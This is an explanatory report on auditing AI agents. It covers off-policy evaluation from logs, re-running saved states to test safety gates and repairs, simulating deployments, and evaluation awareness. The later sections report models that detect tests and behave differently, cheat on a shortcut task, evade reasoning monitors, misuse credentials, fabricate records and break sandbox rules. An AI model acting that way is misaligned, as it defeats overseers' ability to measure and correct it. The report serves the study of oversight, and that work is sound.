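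The score was harder to estimate in a simulated moon landing. The new agent's true score was about 14, and the typical error rose from 11 to 12 when the logs grew from 1,000 to 5,000 runs. Adding 50 designed probes to 1,000 runs reduced the error to 5.3, still more than a third of the true score.

The third test used recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The logs showed human drivers, and the agent under study was a driving program that lost points for leaving the road or overlapping another object. All the probes ran in a simulator, so they put no one at risk. With 1,000 logged scenes and 50 designed probes, the error was 0.011, compared with 0.023 for 50 runs of the driving program and 0.038 for the logs alone. The designed probes had the lowest error in six of seven settings. In the seventh, which had only 500 logged scenes, running the driving program gave a slightly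 lower error, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Methods that multiply weights over a run were too unstable to include in the comparison.

The method estimates an average score, which rare, serious failures barely affect. Auditors are often more interested in those failures than in the average, but the paper leaves them to future work.

### Agents that act through text

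The grid and the moon lander each offer four actions, and the driving study sorted its controls into 25 groups. A refund agent writes messages, and even two agents with the same intentions would rarely choose the same words. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the new agent gives each token of a 300-token message a probability 2% lower than the current agent does, the message gets a weight of 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002. A long message therefore causes the same problem as a long run. Vendors also may not reveal token probabilities.

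In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in four kinds of task, including simulated shopping and housework. The importance weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers mixed each new agent with different amounts of random action and used several methods to rank the mixtures from logs. Plain importance weighting tended to rank them in reverse order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61, even though it was given the old agent's probabilities. The doubly robust method averaged −0.15.

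Their own method trains a simulator on the logs to predict what the agent would see after each action, then runs the new agent inside it. It averaged +0.82, but most of these comparisons involved only five mixtures, and telling a competent agent from a partly random one is easier than comparing two competent versions. A correct ranking also doesn't give the shop a failure rate. The simulator passes its predictions directly into the agent's internal representation of text, which requires access that a vendor might refuse.

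Xiang and colleagues match answers by meaning instead of exact wording. People grade the old model's answers, and a separate grading model grades both the old and new models' answers. The method then corrects the grading model's errors using the human grades of the old answers most similar to the new ones. In one test, it estimated how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other models with an average error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for the doubly robust method. When a simple count of words and phrases replaced the representation of meaning, the error rose to 11.4 points. The method handles only single answers, and it needs fresh answers from the new model. Matching by meaning is also risky for agents. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ by one negation can have similar representations but very different consequences, as "refund approved"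 and "refund not approved" would.

The shop's auditor could sort actions into a few kinds, such as paying, refusing, escalating and asking for proof. The auditor would then disconnect the tools, give each logged claim to both versions 20 times, and count how often each kind of action comes next. These counts would replace the missing probabilities, and weighting could then give a usable estimate for a single decision. However, a polite request for proof and a misleading one would count as the same action.

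If an agent nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, its logs contain almost no examples of the alternatives. To collect some, the shop could copy Bing and have its software escalate a random 5% of claims, since an unnecessary escalation does little harm, but it could not reasonably have the software wrongly refuse claims at random.

Weighting also takes the new agent's choices as given and estimates only their consequences. If the new version has started to stall customers late in the refund window, an auditor can't learn that from the old logs. The auditor has to put the new version in that position, for example by continuing a logged run from a saved state.

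## Re-running logged cases from a saved state

A saved state is a stored copy of the environment and the agent's context at one step of a run. The auditor restores the copy, changes one thing, such as an action or the version of the agent, and lets the agent continue. Unlike importance weighting, this produces outcomes that are not already in the logs.

### Restore, change and continue

Suppose the log of the lamp claim shows that the agent opened only a small preview of the customer's first photograph before it asked for a sharper one. The auditor restores the state just before that step, opens the full-size photograph instead, and lets the same agent continue 20 times. In 14 of these re-runs it pays without asking for another photograph. (The numbers are made up.)

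The preview looks responsible, but the agent's choices depend partly on chance, and it might have paid in some of the re-runs anyway. The auditor therefore also makes 20 placebo re-runs, which start from the same state and keep the original action of opening the preview. If the agent pays in five of those, the full-size photograph raised the payment rate from 25% to 70%, or by 45 percentage points. In general,

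effect = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(new action) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(original action)

where k is the number of re-runs of each kind, and Yⱼ is 1 if re-run j ends well and 0 if it doesn't. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this formula to score how well models correct failed runs, and call the result causal repair.

In Canale and Soulis's placebo re-runs, which restarted failed runs at a random step and kept the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without placebo re-runs, an auditor would credit those successes to the correction being tested. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) makes a similar point about restarting a failed task from the beginning. The second try can succeed through ordinary variation rather than real repair, so success alone doesn't show that the original fault is gone.

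A single case also needs many re-runs. With 20 of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the 45-point difference is about 28 points either way. With five of each kind and the same rates, it would be about 55 points, so the auditor could not rule out that the full-size photograph made no difference.

### What the saved state has to contain

A re-run is informative only if the restored agent is in the same position as the original. It needs the same files and records, the same messages and tool results in its context, and the same number of steps left. It also needs the same model and settings, unless the auditor wants to change the model.

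Canale and Soulis can rebuild any state because their simulated environment always responds to the same actions in the same way. They repeat every recorded action from the start and check that each response matches the log byte for byte. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead copied a coding agent's sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) before every step that a monitor scored above a set level of risk. For 7,200 runs, this required 16,456 copies and 441 gigabytes of storage. A company usually has to save such copies while the agent is working, because the records will have changed by the time an auditor arrives a month later.

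Leaving out part of the state can change how an agent behaves in a re-run, as another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second then took over in the same workspace. The second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of these relays. When it started the same tasks in a clean workspace, the rate was 17.8%. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace brought the rate back to about 11.8%. Restoration can also fail. In an earlier version of their method, all ten checks of states restored from later in a run failed.

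Other people and outside services are much harder to restore. If the agent asks the lamp's owner a different question in a re-run, nobody knows how she would have answered. The carrier may have updated its delivery records since, and the payment provider won't reverse a refund for a re-run. The auditor can reuse the owner's recorded reply if the agent makes the same request, or have a model play her part, which adds the model's errors to the result. Stopping at the agent's next decision is often safer. The auditor then learns whether the agent would have paid or asked again, but not whether the owner would eventually have got her money.

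Zhao and colleagues compared only files in their restoration checks, and Canale and Soulis worked entirely in simulation, so neither paper measures how much error comes from people and services that an auditor can't restore. Zhao and colleagues do show how much error an audit can tolerate. Suppose a new rule would affect 40% of the shop's runs, and restoring them imperfectly could shift their chance of failure by up to 10 percentage points. The overall estimate could then be wrong by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If the shop requires a failure rate below 7% and the re-runs put it at 4%, the margin is only 3 points, so no number of extra re-runs would settle whether the rule is acceptable.

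### When a company changes a rule

A company often wants to change a rule that applies to every run, such as one that decides when to block the agent's actions. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of rule a gate. A monitor scores the risk of each tool call, and the gate uses the score to let the call through, end the run, or refuse the call and let the agent try something else.

They put each logged run through the new gate up to the first point where the new gate would have acted differently from the old one. If the two gates would have acted the same throughout, the logged outcome stands. If the new gate would have ended the run, the company has to decide how to count a stopped run, because the log contains no stopped runs. If the new gate would have refused a call and let the agent continue, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next. This method assumes that nothing else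 changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate in advance, because announcing the gate can change what the agent does.

In a made-up example, the monitor scores a run's four steps at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old gate let every step through, but a new gate that ends the run at any score above 0.94 would stop it at the third. Suppose the log records that the run caused harm but not at which step. The new gate would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the gate instead refused only the third call and let the run continue, the agent would receive a refusal that isn't in the log, and might then give up, find a harmless alternative or do something worse.

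A new rule at the refund shop could have the same effect. If the software blocked the agent's second request for a photograph and let the agent choose again, an auditor could not tell from the old logs whether the agent would then pay or reject the claim.

Deciding how to count a stopped run can matter a good deal. In a log of 1,000 runs, Zhao and colleagues predicted that a stopping gate would leave harm in 3.9% of runs, and measured 3.0% when they ran the gate live. Both figures assume that a stopped run does no harm afterwards. The gate stopped 37.2% of the logged runs before any harm, so if a stopped run later causes harm with probability p, the predicted rate is

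0.039 + 0.372p

This exceeds 10% once p passes about 0.16. At the shop, stopping a claim can harm the customer, who is left waiting for her money.

### What 7,200 logged runs could not decide

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran a coding model as an agent in a sandbox and tested two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent retry. Harm meant executing a command that broke one of four rules, such as bans on using the network or deleting files outside the agent's own folders. The log came from 7,200 runs without blocking. For each gate, they re-ran only the logged runs it would have interrupted, then finalized their predictions before comparing them with live runs under that gate.

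| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of logged runs it would have interrupted | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Harm rate, after re-runs | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Harm rate, live | 0.288 | 0.165 |

The strict gate would not have interrupted 4,271 of the 7,200 runs, and 387 of those caused harm. In another 92, it would have refused only the final step, so the outcome was already settled, and 23 of those involved harm. In the remaining 2,837, the agent would have carried on after a refusal. If all of those had ended in harm, the rate would have been (387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200 ≈ 0.451, which is the upper limit. The lower limit of 0.100 assumes that the agent does nothing more after a refusal, so that only earlier harm counts. In the re-runs, 730 of the 2,837 involved harm, which gives a rate of (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 ≈ 0.158.

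Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show with 95% confidence that it kept harm at or below 0.25 and task success at or above 0.37. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. After the re-runs, they approved the strict gate and rejected the lenient one, and the live runs led to the same decisions. If they had treated every refusal as the end of the run, they would have estimated the lenient gate's harm rate at 0.2445 and, taking that estimate at face value, approved the gate.

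The re-runs needed 15% as many calls to the agent as the full live test of both gates. A smaller live test would also have reached the right decisions about 90% of the time, but with twice as many calls as the re-runs. These comparisons leave out the calls needed to produce the original log. If the company had to produce the log for this purpose, the log and re-runs together would take about twice as many calls as the smaller live test. The method therefore suits a company that already has logs and saved states from ordinary work.

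In all four retry-gate comparisons, live harm was 0.001 to 0.008 higher than the re-runs predicted. If errors in either direction were equally likely, four in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The pattern could also mean that restored runs make an agent look slightly safer than it is. The agents came from one family of models and did not try to evade oversight, and without a gate about a third of the main experiment's runs caused harm. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work for rare failures or for an agent that hides what it does.

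### Missing times and new models

Leaving out one field can make a log much less useful. In a separate log of 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could show with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep harm at or below 6.4%. Without a record of when each harm occurred, they could only show a limit of 15.9%, because they had to count 37 runs as harmful instead of 12. In the other 25, the harm might have come before the gate stopped the run. More runs with the same field missing would not solve this. A company may still be able to recover the times if it keeps every tool call in order. In a simulated airline booking service, a program recovered them for all 1,200 runs by rechecking the logged calls.

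Longer runs leave more uncertainty for re-runs to resolve. With a limit of 40 steps, the share of runs that a retry gate would not have interrupted fell from 77% after the first step to 57% by the end. The log doesn't show how the interrupted runs would have ended with the gate in place, so from the log alone, the harm rate with the gate could be anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%.

Replacing the model usually makes the old log useless for this kind of replay. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the logged inputs and the same random seeds, it reproduced none of 99 runs, while the old model reproduced all 99. An auditor can still place the shop's new agent in the old agent's saved states to see whether it stalls customers there. But the new agent may reach such situations more or less often than the old one, so the auditor needs new runs from the first step to estimate how often it stalls customers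 overall.

### Correcting a failed run with one action

Canale and Soulis used re-runs to test whether models can find and correct the mistakes of other agents. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and adjust stock. To work out compensation for a late delivery, for example, an agent may have to ignore an outdated policy, subtract earlier refunds and avoid confusing two customers with the same name. They collected 62 failed runs, with a median length of 59 steps, and kept only failures that the same agent usually repeated.

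Each of 13 models read every failed run and was told that the run had failed, but not why. The model had to choose one step and replace the agent's action there. The software discarded any explanatory text in the replacement, so the model could not simply send the agent instructions. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its own action.

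Grok 4.7 had the highest placebo-corrected score, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The comparison was also uneven because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4. Correcting for the placebo changed the order of some models. Claude Fable 5.1's corrections led to success more often than Claude Opus 5.5's (47.7% against 45.5%), but its placebo-corrected score was lower (36.1 against 42.9) because the agent would have recovered without help more often at the steps Fable chose.

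In one run, an agent handling a late delivery sent an email that failed the final check. Nine of the models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five re-runs, compared with one of five placebo re-runs. Two others had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, and it then succeeded in three of five re-runs, compared with none with the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund just before the email. None of its five re-runs succeeded, while three of the placebo re-runs did. With so few re-runs, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that the correction did damage.

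Five of the 62 failures persisted in every re-run, whichever model was used. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, and correcting one leaves the others in place.

### Why labels of "the decisive step" mislead

Researchers usually test such diagnoses by comparing them with the step that a person or a model has labeled as the one where the run went wrong. But it may be possible to save the run at any of several steps, as the late-delivery case shows, and this test counts only the labeled step as correct.

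A system can also score well against labels without understanding the failure. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step agrees with the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests. On failures whose decisive step a re-run could confirm, the same strategy did little better than chance. In a similar test, Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run, and its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

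Canale and Soulis also ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the step that most of the others chose, which is how the models would be scored if the majority choice served as the label. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on repair, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.43. Some of that disagreement is probably noise. When they split the failures into two random halves and ranked the models by repair on each, the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.47.

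### Explaining a failure and preventing one

A model that can explain a failure afterwards may still be poor at preventing it. Canale and Soulis had five models supervise 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The supervising model saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. It could replace one action per run and did not know how the run would end.

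Four of these models had also diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points as a diagnoser but only 30.6 as a supervisor, a statistically significant difference. For the other three models, the two scores did not differ detectably, so these results don't show that the gap is common.

GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, but 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the point it chose when it later diagnosed the same run. If the refund shop chose a monitor by how well it explained old failures, it could pick one that corrects the agent at the wrong moment.

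### Confirming an auditor's flags

Re-runs can also test whether an action an auditor has flagged would break a rule. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that are acceptable in one situation and forbidden in another. The refusal of the lamp claim is an example, because the same message is correct if the first photograph was unreadable and wrong if it was clear.

Researchers built 100 pairs of runs that end in the same action, where only one run in each pair breaks a policy. A model that saw only the final action detected 9 of the 100 violations. A model that first worked out the relevant facts from the earlier steps detected 96, and passed 94 of the 100 harmless runs. The researchers designed the violations to be invisible in the final action, so the 9% detection rate does not measure how often a simple check would miss violations in ordinary work.

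Cong and colleagues then spent four weeks auditing a marketing agent used by an online retailer. When the auditing model flagged a final action, they replayed it in an isolated sandbox. Fixed rules then checked the record of events, and a flag counted only if the replayed action broke a policy. By this measure, residual risk was 0.61, while the usual count of harmful outcomes gave 0.08. They define residual risk as a share of risky runs, so the figure doesn't mean that 61% of all the agent's actions would have broken a policy. In a typical case, a promotional draft contained internal prices but the agent had not yet sent it to an outside platform.

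The replay removes flags on actions that would have been harmless in the situation the auditor described, but it doesn't check that description. If the auditing model wrongly described the draft as containing internal prices, the replay would start from the same mistake. The replay also can't find violations the model never flagged. Cong and colleagues don't report how many flags the replay removed, so it is unclear how much this step improved the audit.

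### A repair is not a cause

Correcting a step can save a run even if that step did not cause the failure. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy could repair the run, but so could replacing the payment, even though the mistake began at step 5. In their experiment, models chose to correct the last step in 117 diagnoses, and the agent then succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because the run had lacked one final action. *Repair or Resample?* likewise found that a repair guided by a visible symptom can succeed without identifying a single root cause.

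In the lamp claim, replacing the refusal on day 31 with a payment would repair the run every time but would not explain why the agent asked for a second photograph. To study that, the auditor has to go back to day 27 and change the possible causes one at a time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent asks for another photograph in 75% of placebo re-runs, in 30% of re-runs where it sees the full-size photograph, and in 35% of re-runs where the shop's ticket timer keeps running while a customer replies. Either change would probably have saved the claim. Naming only one cause would be misleading, because the poor preview and the pause in the timer both contributed.

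These results describe only one claim. If keeping the timer running also reduces requests across a random sample of saved claims, including those with clear photographs, the auditor has evidence that the agent tends to favour a short queue. If it reduces requests only when the agent has seen a blurred preview, the shop should fix the preview before repeating the test.

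## Whether results from tests hold in real use

Paired tests and re-runs put an agent in an artificial situation, and the agent may detect this. For example, if a payment goes through unusually fast, the refund agent may infer that the claim is a test and handle it differently from a real one. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

The term "evaluation awareness" covers three separate claims about a model, which are that it can distinguish tests from real use, that it mentions this in its output, and that it behaves differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured. Only a change in behaviour makes a test result misleading. The refund agent could recognise every planted claim and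 still decide it as it would a real one. It could also behave better in tests without mentioning them, so an auditor who searched its written reasoning for remarks about testing would find nothing.

### Telling a test from real use

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine leading models transcripts from a set of 1,000, drawn from 61 sources, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

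Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors. Scores also depended on the wording of the question, and a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, understated other models' scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

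Before a paired test, the shop's auditor could run a small version of this check by giving the agent's model a mix of real and planted claims and asking it which are planted. If the model does no better than chance, its ability to recognize planted claims is unlikely to explain the results of the paired test.

### Saying so

Models recognise tests far more often than they mention it. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 15 tests for scheming from a study that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published with OpenAI in September 2025. Separate copies of GPT-5.2, asked to classify the runs, labelled at least 99.6% of the runs in each test as evaluations. In 26.8% of the runs, GPT-5.2 wrote during the run that it was being evaluated. Nearly all of these runs came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and in eight of the 15 tests it never wrote this.

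A model can get better at recognizing evaluations while disclosing that it recognizes them less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

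*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. In each model, activity in at least one layer distinguished test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary chat.

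A model that often writes that it is in a test causes problems for evaluators. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one of Anthropic's models for this reason.

### Acting differently

The Apollo Research and OpenAI study trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, both models mentioned testing more often after this training, and also after ordinary training to improve their abilities. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that in such tests, explicit reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. Part of any apparent improvement in test results may therefore come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

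Other experiments found little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added or removed sentences about testing in the reasoning of open models partway through a task. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that this changed the models' behaviour only slightly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

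Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% of runs for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.

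Anthropic's own figures for the same underlying model, which it also offers as Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards, are harder to use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the November 2026 system card, for which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge model scored them. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a test result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, similarly reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

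A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that models behaved less safely in a test than in real use, even though they showed more awareness of being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

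The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones.

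The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it mistook a planted claim for a test of fraud detection, it might demand a second photograph, which it would never ask of a real customer, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it stalls real customers.

### Telling the agent about a new rule

An agent may also react to information about oversight during ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues' method for replaying logs assumes that an agent doesn't know about a new rule in advance. They tested what happens when it does by running each of 400 tasks three times: without a gate, with a gate that ended risky runs, and with the same gate announced in the agent's instructions.

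Based on the logs from the runs without a gate, the gate was expected to abort about 152 runs. It aborted 153 when unannounced and 181 when announced, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 12). Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 runs in each of the three conditions, so the gate aborted more runs when it was announced, with no visible effect on safety.

Zhao and colleagues point out that any change to the instructions might have altered the agent's behaviour, so it may not have been anticipating the gate. A fourth set of runs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help to separate these explanations. Either way, if the shop plans to tell its agent about a limit on photograph requests, it should test the limit with that wording in place.

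### Simulating a release from real conversations

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real use. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misbehaviour came from a method of this kind, which they call Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Choose conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
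3. Search these responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count the failures. The failure rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real traffic and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

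For nine kinds of prohibited content, the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. They turned the results of those tests into forecasts by fitting a line to three earlier models' test results and rates in real use. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for five of the nine kinds.

| Prohibited content | Real rate | Forecast from simulation | Forecast from usual tests |
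|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates than the usual tests' forecasts for six of the nine. Its median error was a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the usual tests, and its largest was 3.5, compared with more than 30. Forecasts from a line fitted to only three models are unreliable, so some of the difference may be due to the conversion rather than the tests. The team also corrected a mistake in the usual tests' forecasts after seeing the real rates, so it doesn't treat the result as confirmatory.

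The simulation uncovered calculator hacking, a form of browser-tool misuse that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The discovery was made in retrospect, but the automatic search would have found the behaviour before that release. The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Like a placebo re-run, this keeps the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference must come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

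The simulated conversations also looked much less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for real traffic, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the runs in ordinary tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas an unreleased model has to continue another model's. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation and found that the model that originally wrote it still affected how test-like it seemed. A simulated conversation might therefore seem more test-like to a new model than it did to GPT-5.2.

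### Runs with tools

Agents need a different set-up because their next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' outputs. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI staff, with the then unreleased GPT-5.5 as the agent.

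The model that simulated the tools had access to the rest of the original run and to replies to similar calls in other runs. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it was at the time, and had read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared one real and one simulated ending of the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

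When GPT-5.4 acted as the agent in its own old runs, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic for that model. The published results for GPT-5.5, however, are forecasts, with no comparison to its later use. A stronger model may also detect flaws that the judge missed. In December 2026, according to Infobae, OpenAI warned that more capable models detect inconsistencies in tool replies more easily, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

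### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. The researchers had three newer models rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The average forecast of misbehavior was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When two models were compared, forecasts from WildChat were right about which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

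Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

The forecasts were worst for the behaviour that matters most in an audit of agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and separated six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, including false claims about tools and finished tasks. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this difference, since the average error across all kinds of misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.6. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they hardly resemble an agent's work.

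The refund shop's auditor is better placed here because the shop's own logs contain the right kind of conversation. The auditor could take 10,000 logged conversations, cut each one off at a random customer message, let the new version of the agent respond, and count its unnecessary requests for proof.

### What a simulated release leaves out

Rare failures are unlikely to appear in a simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI also looks for rarer failures with auditing agents that use a large amount of computing power. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

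The grading also depends on the model's written reasoning, because some kinds of deception are visible only there. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read this reasoning. A forecast of such a model's failures could be too low because the grader misses some failures in the sample.

Long runs are a further problem because the unreleased model writes only one response, and another model wrote everything before it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, but the main study left out Codex, whose runs can involve hundreds of tool calls. In the lamp claim, for example, the new agent might take over on day 31, after the old agent had already asked for the second photograph. The auditor would learn whether the new agent refuses the claim at that point,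 but not whether it would have asked for the photograph. As Menon and colleagues found with drift, a new model may also continue in the direction an older one took, so its response could partly reflect the old agent's habits.

Customers would have reacted differently to a different agent. The lamp's owner sent a sharper photograph because the old agent asked for one. If the new agent had asked her to describe the damage instead, she might have answered the same day, but no logged conversation contains that answer. People may also start using a more capable agent for other things. The forecasts stayed reasonably accurate from one GPT-5 release to the next, but Williams and colleagues say this is no evidence of how accurate they would be after a large change in a model's capabilities.

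A small live trial would cover some of this. The shop could give the new version a random 5% of claims and have staff check every refusal before it goes out. It could then compare the new version's requests for proof with the forecast and with the old agent's requests over the same weeks.

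## How the method of financial audit compares

Financial auditors also deal with a mild form of evaluation awareness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, warns that staff may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. Outside lenders and investors still rely on auditors' conclusions, and many people who want audits of AI agents take financial audit as their model. Some of its steps suit the refund agent much better than others.

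### An audit of the shop's refunds account

Suppose an accounting firm audits the refund shop's annual accounts, which show $806,000 in refunds across 16,120 payments. (The shop's figures in this section are all made up.) The shop's management publishes that total and so asserts, among other things, that the payments happened and that none is missing. The auditor judges these assertions against accounting rules that both sides know.

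The auditor first works out where the total could be wrong. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the standard on audits of internal control, recommends a walkthrough for this. The auditor follows one refund from the customer's message to the ledger and questions staff at each important step. The auditor also sets materiality, the size of error that would matter to a reader of the accounts. Here it might be $100,000 for the accounts as a whole and $60,000 for refunds. The lower figure leaves room for errors in other accounts and for errors the auditor misses.

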